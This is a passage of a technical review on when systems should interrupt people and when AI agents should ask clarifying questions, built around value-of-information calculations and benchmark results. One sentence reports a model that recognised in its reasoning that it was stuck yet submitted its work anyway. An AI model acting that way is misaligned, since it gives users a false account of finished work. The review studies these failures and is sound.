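Mediated delivery can also wait for a breakpoint in the person's work. Iqbal and Bailey (2010) describe Oasis, software that controls when other programs can show a message. An email program might request the next large, medium or small breakpoint, and Oasis monitors the person's activity and signals the program when one occurs. Oasis can detect large breakpoints from the operating system alone, but it needs a plug-in for each application to detect smaller ones. Iqbal and Bailey had written plug-ins for only two applications.

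*Effects of intelligent notification management on users and their tasks* (2008) tested delivering notifications at breakpoints. This reduced frustration compared with immediate delivery, and people reacted to the messages faster once they appeared. The best kind of breakpoint depended on how relevant the message was, so it seems reasonable to show a message about the current task at the next small breakpoint and keep unrelated news for a large one.

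The system had held the news back, so the faster reactions don't mean that people got it sooner. A request to wait for a large breakpoint needs a time limit.

### Batching notifications

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested scheduled delivery in daily life. They analysed data from the 237 smartphone owners in India who completed the study. After a normal week, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or never. People could still open any app to look for messages.

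| Average | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Feeling productive (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.61 | 3.97 | 3.68 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Feeling of missing important notifications (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

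Delivering notifications in three batches a day made people more attentive, less stressed and more productive by their own account, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. (The drop in productivity reported in the paper's abstract contradicts the paper's data.) They also worried more about missing something, though their general anxiety didn't clearly rise. People who got no notifications also worried more about missing something and were more anxious, but they didn't become more attentive.

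Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear benefit. Fitz and colleagues present batching as a way to make notifications predictable, but hourly delivery is just as predictable. Having fewer interruptions may therefore matter more than having them at regular times.

The researchers tested 28 measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. Another 108 people started but answered too few surveys to be included, although the dropout rate was similar with and without batching. Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and two weeks is too short to show whether the worry fades.

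Results for email are less consistent. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* describes the evidence as mixed and points to a lack of tests in ordinary workplaces.

### Switching notifications off

In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2017), Pielot and Rello asked 30 volunteers to silence notifications on all their devices for 24 hours, and compared that day with a normal one. Half had the silent day first. The volunteers rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

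| Statement | Normal day | Silent day |
|---|---|---|
| I felt distracted | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| I felt productive | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| I felt stressed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| I felt worried about missing notifications | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| I felt connected with my social group | 3.9 | 3.1 |

Eight people said they missed something important or urgent, and 12 said they checked their devices more often than usual. One of them spent the whole afternoon holding the phone after a friend got angry about a forgotten reply. Other people forgot about their phones for long periods. Stress may have stayed the same on average because the silence relieved some people and worried others.

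Pielot and Rello's sample probably leaves out some of the people whom going without notifications would have harmed most. They had planned a full week without notifications, but many people refused, and three declined even a single day because they felt their jobs required constant availability.

After Pielot and Rello's study, 22 of the volunteers planned to switch off some notifications or silence their phones at certain times, and two years later 13 of them had kept to their plans. In an earlier field study, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had 20 office workers turn off email notifications for a week. Most opened their email less often on impulse, but some checked it more, and they all turned the notifications back on because they valued knowing what had arrived. Pielot and Rello's volunteers could keep alerts from the people and apps they cared about, which may be why more of them stuck with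 the change.

Switching off push notifications remains common advice. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) notes that there is still little evidence on whether it works.

All these trials treated messages alike, whether they came from a shop or a child's school. This probably explains much of the worry, since people who know that urgent messages will still get through have less reason to keep checking. A system that estimates expected criticality could deliver urgent messages immediately and hold back the rest, but it would have to be reliable enough for people to stop checking.

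### A procedure for choosing

A designer can choose a delivery method for each alert in four steps:

1. Multiply the expected loss per minute by the minutes until the person would probably look anyway. If the result is less than the cost of the gentlest interruption, show the item passively, in a list or as a badge without sound.
2. Otherwise, if the news can wait for hours, put it in a batch at a time the person has chosen.
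3. If it can't, estimate when the person will next be free. If waiting until then would cost less than interrupting now, hold the alert and set a time limit.
4. If waiting would cost more, or if the person is already free, deliver the alert now in the form with the highest net value.

Warnings about safety or serious financial loss should skip these steps and go out immediately.

Each choice tends to fail in its own way:

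| Choice | Signs that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Interrupt now | People dismiss the alert unread, mute the sender, or make mistakes when they return to work |
| Wait | Most alerts reach the time limit while the person is still busy, or people say the "free" moments weren't free |
| Batch | People keep opening the app between batches, worry about missing something, or find urgent items in a batch too late |
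| Show passively | People find the item after it has stopped being useful, or never open the list |

People complain about alerts that annoy them, but they may never learn that the system held back an alert that would have helped. A designer who relies on complaints will therefore tend to hold back too many alerts. The system can record when each item stopped being useful and when the person first saw it, and the designer can regularly check the items that people saw too late.

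## Deciding whether a clarifying question is worth asking

Unlike an alert, which is useful as soon as the person has read it, a clarifying question helps only if the person answers and the agent then does something better than it would have done anyway. So before asking, the agent has to predict what the person might say and how it would act on each answer. Dong and colleagues turned this prediction into a procedure that a language model can carry out before every question.

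### The calculation

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book "the usual hotel" in London, and the traveller's past trips include two hotels. In the procedure that Dong and colleagues describe, the agent takes six steps:

1. List what the person might want, and give each possibility θ a probability b(θ).
2. Find the best action under those probabilities. Its value is V(b), the highest result of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a) for any action a, where U(θ, a) is what action a is worth to someone who wants θ.
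3. Write some candidate questions. For each one, estimate the probability of every possible answer y: p(y) = Σ p(y | θ) × b(θ).
4. For each answer, work out the new probabilities b_y and the value of the best action under them, V(b_y).
5. Average these values to get the expected value after the answer: Σ p(y) × V(b_y).
6. Subtract the value of acting now, V(b), and the cost of the question, c.

The agent asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero, and then repeats the calculation with the person's actual answer. It acts when no question has a positive result or when it has reached a maximum number of questions.

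| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of what the person wants | The model reads the conversation and states them, for instance how likely the person is to prefer a lower price, a higher price or neither |
| Candidate questions | The model writes them, five at a time in the guessing games |
| Probabilities of the answers | The model answers the question as if each possibility in turn were true |
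| Updated probabilities | The model rereads the conversation with an imagined answer added and states new ones |
| Value of each action | The designer sets it, through the task's scoring |
| Cost of a question | The designer sets it |

In probability theory, the average of the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the original probability. A language model estimates these probabilities separately, so they may not satisfy this rule, but a designer can check whether they do. If the model gives one hotel a 70% chance now, but its updated figures for that hotel average 85%, part of the calculated benefit of asking comes from the inconsistency rather than the answer.

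### An example with two readings

Suppose the traveller in the hotel request means the hotel near the office with probability 0.7 and the one near the airport with probability 0.3. The right booking has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0. Booking the hotel near the office without asking has an expected value of 0.7, and a correct answer from the traveller raises it to 1, a gain of 0.3. If the interruption cost is 0.1, the net gain is 0.2, so the agent should ask.

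People can answer wrongly because they misread the question or reply in a hurry. Suppose the traveller names the right hotel 90% of the time. The agent then hears "airport" with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the traveller wants the airport hotel after that answer is 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.79. The agent should follow the answer whichever hotel the traveller names, and it will be right 90% of the time.

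| Answers that are correct | Expected value after asking | Value of the answer | After subtracting a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |

An answer that is right 70% of the time is worthless here, because the agent already chooses correctly 70% of the time without asking. If answers are less reliable than that, an agent that follows them does worse than one that never asks. A reply such as "whatever you think" adds no information, but it doesn't make the agent's choice worse. If one reply in five is like that and the rest are correct, an answer is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average.

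### Acting first and being corrected

The example assumes that a wrong booking is final, but the person can often correct it. If the traveller notices the wrong hotel and can fully correct the mistake at a loss of k, booking at once is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k. Asking first is worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost by asking, so it is better only if c is less than 0.3k.

With free cancellation, the repair cost k might be 0.2, so a question may cost at most 0.06. A question costing 0.1 would then not be worth asking, though it would be if k were 0.5, which raises the limit to 0.15. The limit never rises above 0.3, because if a repair costs more than 1, the traveller would do better to keep the wrong hotel.

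This comparison depends on the traveller noticing the mistake. If they miss one wrong booking in five, the expected loss from a wrong booking with k = 0.2 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. The limit then rises from 0.06 to about 0.11, so the question costing 0.1 is once again worth asking. An agent that relies on corrections should therefore state clearly what it has done and how it interpreted the request.

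### Confidence thresholds, fixed numbers and information gain

Many agents use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence in the best action is below a fixed threshold. This rule can give the same result as the full calculation. If the right action is worth R, a wrong one is worth nothing, asking has a cost of c and the answer is certain to be correct, then asking is worthwhile when confidence is below 1 − c ÷ R. When c is 0.1, that threshold is 0.90 if R is 1 and 0.99 if R is 10. A single threshold can't suit both tasks, and adjusting it for every combination of stakes and cost amounts to doing the full calculation by hand.

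Asking a fixed number of questions is cruder still, because the agent asks as many about a clear request as about a vague one.

Other methods choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools. But *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it fails. An agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the person prefers may reveal a lot about them, but it can't help the agent choose.

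To put numbers on their example, suppose the traveller is equally likely to favour any of four airlines, and that the right flight is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

| Question | Probabilities of the answers | Information gain | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which airline do you prefer? | 25% each | 2 bits | 0 |
| Does price or arrival time matter more? | 70% and 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.3 |

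A rule based on information gain picks the question about airlines. A designer can avoid this error by measuring uncertainty only about which flight is better, but still can't tell from the result in bits whether the answer justifies the interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which a version of Dong and colleagues' rule that used information gain did not reduce the estimated burden on users' attention.

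Information gain is a reasonable guide when the whole task is to find out what the person has in mind, as in a guessing game. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's only goal is certainty and asking questions carries no penalty.

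An answer can also be valuable because it authorises the agent to act, even if it tells the agent nothing new about the person's wishes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes authorisation among the things an answer can change, and an agent seeks it with an approval request.

### How the rule performed in four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks:

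- **Animals:** find which of 100 animals the user has in mind with yes-or-no questions. A correct guess is worth 1.
- **Diagnosis:** find which of 15 conditions a patient has, starting from a real conversation with a doctor. A correct diagnosis is worth 10.
- **Flights:** predict which of three flights a person will prefer, after seeing that person's choices in five earlier rounds.
- **Shopping:** buy a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers have removed details such as size and colour from the request. A language model scores the purchase from 0 to 1.

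The table gives GPT-4.1's scores minus the cost of its questions. The figures for animals and diagnosis are consistent with totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Task | Cost per question | Never ask | Best fixed number | Best confidence threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
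| Flights | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The comparison gives the rival rules an advantage, because Dong and colleagues tried several settings of each and the table shows the best one for each task and cost. A designer wouldn't know the best setting in advance. The value-of-information rule needed no search for a setting and still came first or close to first every time. Its lead was largest for flights, where it asked only roughly one question per choice. In the shop, when questions cost 0.05, never asking was slightly better than any of the rules.

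Considering the stakes helped the value-of-information agent correct a wrong diagnosis. After nine questions, the model was 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong, and a rule that stopped at a threshold of 0.9 would have ended there. The agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70, well above its cost of 0.05, so it continued and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after the thirteenth question. In an animal game, it stopped after eight questions, but the threshold rule continued to seventeen. Dong and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

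The rule did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In a separate comparison on animal and diagnosis tasks, Gemini using the rule beat the best rival by 0.34 to 1.36 points at penalties of up to 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10 it lost to a confidence threshold by 0.90 points, and at 0.20 it scored 0.96 points less than an agent that never asked. If its estimates had been exact, the agent should have expected asking to lower its score and not asked.

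Errors in the estimates probably explain this. The agent chooses the question with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is often too high. This hardly matters when the cost of asking is low, but at a cost of 0.20 a few overestimated questions outweigh the benefit of the good ones.

### Whether the agent can use the answer

The standard calculation assumes that the agent will make the best use of any answer. Huang and colleagues point out that a real agent may ignore or misuse the answer, so they measure a question's value by experiment. From the same point in a conversation, they have the agent finish the task several times after making it ask the question and several times without requiring it to. The difference between the average results is the value of that question for that agent.

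They used these measurements to train both the agent and a small program that predicts which questions are worth asking. They also tested a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues on the same model, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

| Task | Untrained model | With the adapted rule | Trained on measured values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 27% | 49% | 64% |
| Telepathy, a game | 49% | 39% | 58% |

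The adapted rule helped a lot with travel but made the same model worse at the game. So a designer can't assume that a rule for asking that works for one task will work for another, at least with a small model. The measured values also depend on the model, so each new version of an agent needs new measurements. These are difficult to make in real conversations, because nobody can ask a user to go through the same exchange several times.

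Huang and colleagues also compared their measure with information gain as a way of choosing which questions to try during training. Their measure gave better results in all six settings they tested. Information gain improved on unguided choice in four settings and did worse in two.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that compares asking a question with acting at once and possibly being corrected. A language model writes five guesses about what the person means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five possible questions and predicts how the person would reply to each question if each guess were right. The value of acting at once includes the chance that the person will correct the result, which REVOIR estimates as one minus the probability of its best guess. In the hotel example, that chance would be 0.3.

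They tested the system on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the answer depends on which version of the film the person means. In one version of the test the agent's answer was final, and in the other a simulated user could reject it and explain what they had meant. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with correctness scored from 0 to 1. For the two systems that weigh the cost of messages, it shows results under the most generous limits on message length.

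| Method | Questions, answer final | Correctness | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| The same system using information gain | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Asking until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Never asking | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

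ReAct is a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and acting, with no separate rule for when to ask. REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions when users could correct it as when they couldn't, while ReAct asked slightly more. The methods hardly differed in correctness, so there is good evidence that REVOIR asks fewer questions, but not that it gives better answers. REVOIR also needed four to eight times as much text processing as ReAct, which could make users wait longer.

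The other test, ADAPT, has an agent prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for people like those in its examples and 56% for new people. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR also beat an agent that asked at every opportunity by about six points. This advantage can't have come from asking less, since the other agent had more answers to use. REVOIR's prompt contained examples of other people's preferences, and without them it only matched the agent that always asked. But it did so with one-eleventh as many questions, which is the clearest sign that it chose its questions well. The researchers set the cost of a question close to zero, so this test shows little about how the system behaves when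 that cost is high.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the models spend the extra reasoning composing a better answer rather than checking whether they have understood the request. A designer shouldn't expect an agent to ask more carefully just because it reasons for longer.

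However, asking fewer questions isn't always a fault. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered an ambiguous question by covering several readings at once, for example by naming the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and three television versions. These direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. For a factual question, a slightly longer answer can be less work for the reader than an exchange of messages. An agent booking a hotel can't cover several readings this way unless it can hold a room for each one for free.

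### Questions about tool settings

Most agents act by calling tools, and each tool needs certain parameters, such as a date and an airport. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), the agent uses the list of possible values for these parameters to decide what to ask. For example, if someone with two contacts named Alex asks the agent to call "Alex from work" and only one of them has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex they mean.

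When a parameter is unspecified, the agent treats every remaining possible value as equally likely. If a booking could use either of two airports and any of three cabin classes, each of the six combinations has a probability of 1/6. Learning the airport would raise the chance of a correct booking to 1/3, and learning the cabin class would raise it to 1/2, so the agent asks about the class. It subtracts a penalty from a question's estimated gain for each earlier question about the same parameter. It stops asking when the best remaining question would add less than a tenth of its current chance of being right.

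Suri and colleagues tested their method on 716 tasks, including travel bookings, share trading and editing documents. On ambiguous requests, GPT-4o with this method made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.39 questions per task. The next most accurate method made 55.7% correctly and asked 2.56 questions per task. Penalising repeated questions cut their number by 18 to 27% with little effect on accuracy. Many of them had therefore been unnecessary.

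The agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed. This may be partly because the formula doesn't penalise the first question about a parameter. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a wrong font counts as much as selling the wrong shares. The assumption that all possible values are equally likely is also weak, since a traveller who has flown economy twenty times probably wants economy again. A designer could keep the lists of possible values, which are the method's strength, and add probabilities from past behaviour and a penalty for each kind of error based on its severity.

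Suri and colleagues also rewarded questions more during training when the agent's certainty was low. This raised a small model's accuracy in choosing whether to ask, use a tool, answer directly or decline from 37% to 65%. Ordinary training with the same examples raised it to 55%.

### Simulated users

Language models played the user in the tests by Nguyen-Hien, Suri and Huang. Dong and colleagues leave research with real users for later. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the user in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya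 and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

Testing an agent only with ideal users could distort the value of a question in either direction. Real people leave more out of their requests than ideal users do, which makes asking more valuable, but they also answer less reliably. In the hotel example, a drop in reliability from 100% to 80% is enough to cancel the net gain from asking.

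REVOIR remained the most accurate method in the version where its answer was final, even when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "just go with your best guess". The researchers didn't test confident but wrong replies from the user, which do more damage.

The researchers checked their simulated user against nine volunteers, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, and the researchers judged that six of those 10 contradicted what the user was supposed to have meant. People may therefore correct an agent less often than REVOIR predicts, which would make acting first riskier than it looked in the tests.

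### Estimated probabilities and closed answers

Like Horvitz's thresholds, the calculation needs calibrated probabilities. An agent that gives the office hotel a 95% chance when the true figure is 70% doesn't ask, and misses a net gain of 0.2. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. The flight results also hint that questions were undervalued. When a question cost 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 0.28 if the researchers had told it the cost was 0.01, and 0.25 if they had told it the true cost.

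Step 3 also requires a limited set of answers, such as yes or no, so that the model can evaluate each one. A real traveller might reply, "Neither, I'm staying with my sister." If the agent has assigned probability only to the two hotels, it can't account for this reply when it estimates the value of a question. REVOIR reduces the problem by writing new guesses after each message. A designer can also reserve some probability for "something else" and let people answer in their own words.

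### Looking one question ahead

Dong and colleagues' rule and REVOIR both assume that the agent will act after the next answer. This assumption undervalues questions that help only in combination. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess is right 1% of the time. A yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities raises that to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. If each question costs 0.05, an agent following this assumption would never ask one, even though seven such questions would identify the animal at a total cost of 0.35.

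Dong and colleagues' agent nevertheless asked about 11 questions per animal game at that cost, so its estimates of their value must have been far above the exact values. In the game printed in the paper, the model valued an early question at 0.26 when it was 5% confident in its best guess. An answer of yes, no or maybe can at most triple the chance of guessing correctly, in this case from 5% to 15%, so the question was worth no more than 0.10. These inflated estimates seem to have partly offset the agent's tendency to undervalue questions because it looked only one step ahead.

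A model with better probabilities could therefore do worse with this rule, because it would stop asking too soon. An agent can avoid this by calculating the value of several questions together. For the animals, seven questions raise the chance of success from 1% to nearly 100%, which is clearly worth 0.35. The number of possible sequences grows quickly, so the agent can consider only a few of them.

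### A cost that changes

All the calculations so far give each question a fixed cost, and Dong and colleagues calculate the total cost by multiplying the number of questions by c. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments with people in which the harm from an interruption depended on its timing. REVOIR counts words instead of questions, but it assigns no cost to a message below the length limit, even if the message arrives in the middle of a presentation.

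Dong and colleagues note that their rule works with any measure of cost, so a designer can replace c with the expected cost of interrupting the person now. Suppose the cost of asking about the hotel is 0.05 when the traveller is free and 0.5 when they are busy. If there is a 60% chance that they are busy, the expected cost is 0.32. An answer is worth only 0.3, so the agent should wait or book the likelier hotel. If the traveller then sends a message and the chance falls to 20%, the expected cost drops to 0.14 and the agent should ask. Before asking, it should look for the answer in an email or calendar, which would take none of the traveller's attention.

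A fixed cost per question also doesn't account for the benefit of combining questions. Someone who answers three questions in one message has to leave their report and find their place again only once, but Dong and colleagues' formula assigns those questions the same cost as three separate interruptions. Since each answer can help the agent choose the next question, sending them one at a time scores better under the formula, even when a single message would disturb the person much less.

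## When to ask during a long task, and how many questions to allow

An answer is most useful before the agent has done work that depends on it. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange three days of meetings in London and doesn't say which of two offices to use. If the agent asks only after inviting twelve people to the wrong office, it has to move every meeting, and some of the twelve may already have booked trains. In a long task, an agent therefore has to choose when to ask as well as whether to ask, and its designer has to decide how many questions it may ask in total.

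### How finished work limits an answer

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* expresses this as an upper limit on the value of an answer:

Value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the dependent work that the agent has already done. If the traveller's answer was worth $10 at the start and the agent has arranged 40% of the meetings, the answer is now worth at most $6. (The paper defines C(t) as a share of the actions taken so far. Taken literally, that would make an answer worthless as soon as the agent's first action depended on it, so a share of all the dependent work is the more sensible reading.)

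The limit assumes the agent can't redo what it has done. This is roughly true of invitations, but an agent that has written a report in the wrong file format can convert it in seconds, so a late answer about the format is nearly as useful as an early one.

How quickly an answer loses value should also depend on what is missing. The researchers use four categories from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tasks with details deliberately removed:

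- goal: what the agent should produce
- input: which data, file or system it should use
- constraint: a rule or limit, such as a budget
- context: background knowledge, such as who "the team" is.

A mistaken goal misdirects almost every later step, so answers about goals should lose value fastest as the task goes on. Answers about inputs should lose value more slowly, because a mistaken input affects only the steps that use it and the agent can often find the right file itself.

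### Supplying the answer at five points

To test these predictions, the researchers gave agents 84 of the incomplete tasks, prevented them from asking questions, and supplied the missing detail partway through. A typical message read, "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." It arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions. For comparison, agents also did each task with full instructions from the start, and again without ever getting the detail.

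The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real programs. The experiment used four models from late 2025, one of them only on the MCP-Atlas tasks. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
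|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as full instructions, but by the 70% point an answer no longer helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without clarification every model produced JSON, a format meant for programs. Agents that learned early that the user wanted CSV, a simple table format, used it from the start. When the answer came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and when it came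 at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

The researchers conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task. The benefit of these answers does fall less steeply than the benefit of goal answers, but an early input answer added only 13 points, and one at 30% or 50% added 3. Goal and input answers both lost about three-quarters of their early benefit by the 30% point. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal answers kept more of their benefit than input answers. The evidence that early answers are better is therefore stronger than the evidence that different kinds of detail stay useful for different lengths of time.

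According to the paper's abstract, any answer that arrives after the midpoint is also worse than none. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. Even an answer 90% of the way through raised success from 46% to 71% for goals and from 63% to 75% for inputs. Reworking a repair may be easier for a programming agent than restarting a chain of tool calls.

All these figures come from small samples. The MCP-Atlas goal results cover 18 task-model pairs, so the drop from 78% to 50% means 9 successes instead of 14. On TheAgentCompany, models succeeded on at most 29% of tasks of any type even with full instructions, and the timing of goal answers made no visible difference.

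Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of these actions were still useful, such as searching a database to find out which table holds the customers.

Asking early has another advantage, because someone who has just sent a request is probably free to answer and still remembers what they want. The experiment didn't measure this.

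### When models choose to ask

The researchers then let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany tasks.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

These models were told in their instructions that details might be missing and that they should ask, which is more encouragement than most agents get. Gemini 3 Flash still never asked. GPT-5.2 asked a question in half the sessions, which isn't obviously excessive when every task lacked something, though the paper describes it as asking too much.

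The questions came long after the point when goal answers had helped on MCP-Atlas. But goal answers made no measurable difference at any point on TheAgentCompany, so the sessions don't show that asking late did harm.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent that asks all its questions at the start may miss some, because it may not yet know what information is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent could resolve only by asking. In one task, the agent had to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor-racing data, with no definition of "quick". An agent may not notice the problem until it opens the database and finds only a list of times.

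In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11% when it had only the text of the task. Contradictions were easier to spot in advance because the instructions often contained both conflicting statements.

The table gives the results for database tasks. A question was on target if it addressed one of the gaps.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions on target |
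|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The models did worse on programming tasks, where none found more than 36% of the gaps or solved more than 9% of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that programming models have learned so many common patterns that they fill gaps with plausible guesses.

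The drop in solved tasks is steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap. If a task has four independent gaps, a model that finds each one 61% of the time will find all four in only about 14% of attempts. Many everyday requests have only one important gap, so the loss would be smaller. The simulated person also answered "irrelevant question" to anything outside the prepared list, where a real colleague might have said something useful.

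A model can also notice a gap without asking about it. Trinh and colleagues found that in 45% of one type of failure, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve a model's questions. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, with 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. A question therefore gains points on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap, because 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. The model also earned a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. It learned to find more gaps, ask fewer irrelevant questions and solve more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 tasks.

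### Too many questions and too few

Pu and colleagues compared agents that could ask a simulated user about missing details with agents that couldn't. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt, twice as many as Claude, so it took more of the user's attention for the same benefit.

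But on SWE-Bench Pro, asking often helped GPT-5.2. It asked questions in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude asked in 11% and its success rate did not improve. A designer can't tell from the number of questions alone whether an agent asks too much.

The wording of a request can also hide a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Removing the detail completely sometimes made its absence easier to notice.

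Telling an agent how busy its user is changes how often it asks. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user in 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks and measured what share of each task's checkpoints it completed on average.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Points gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, and wants no guessing | 266 | 25.6 |
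| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

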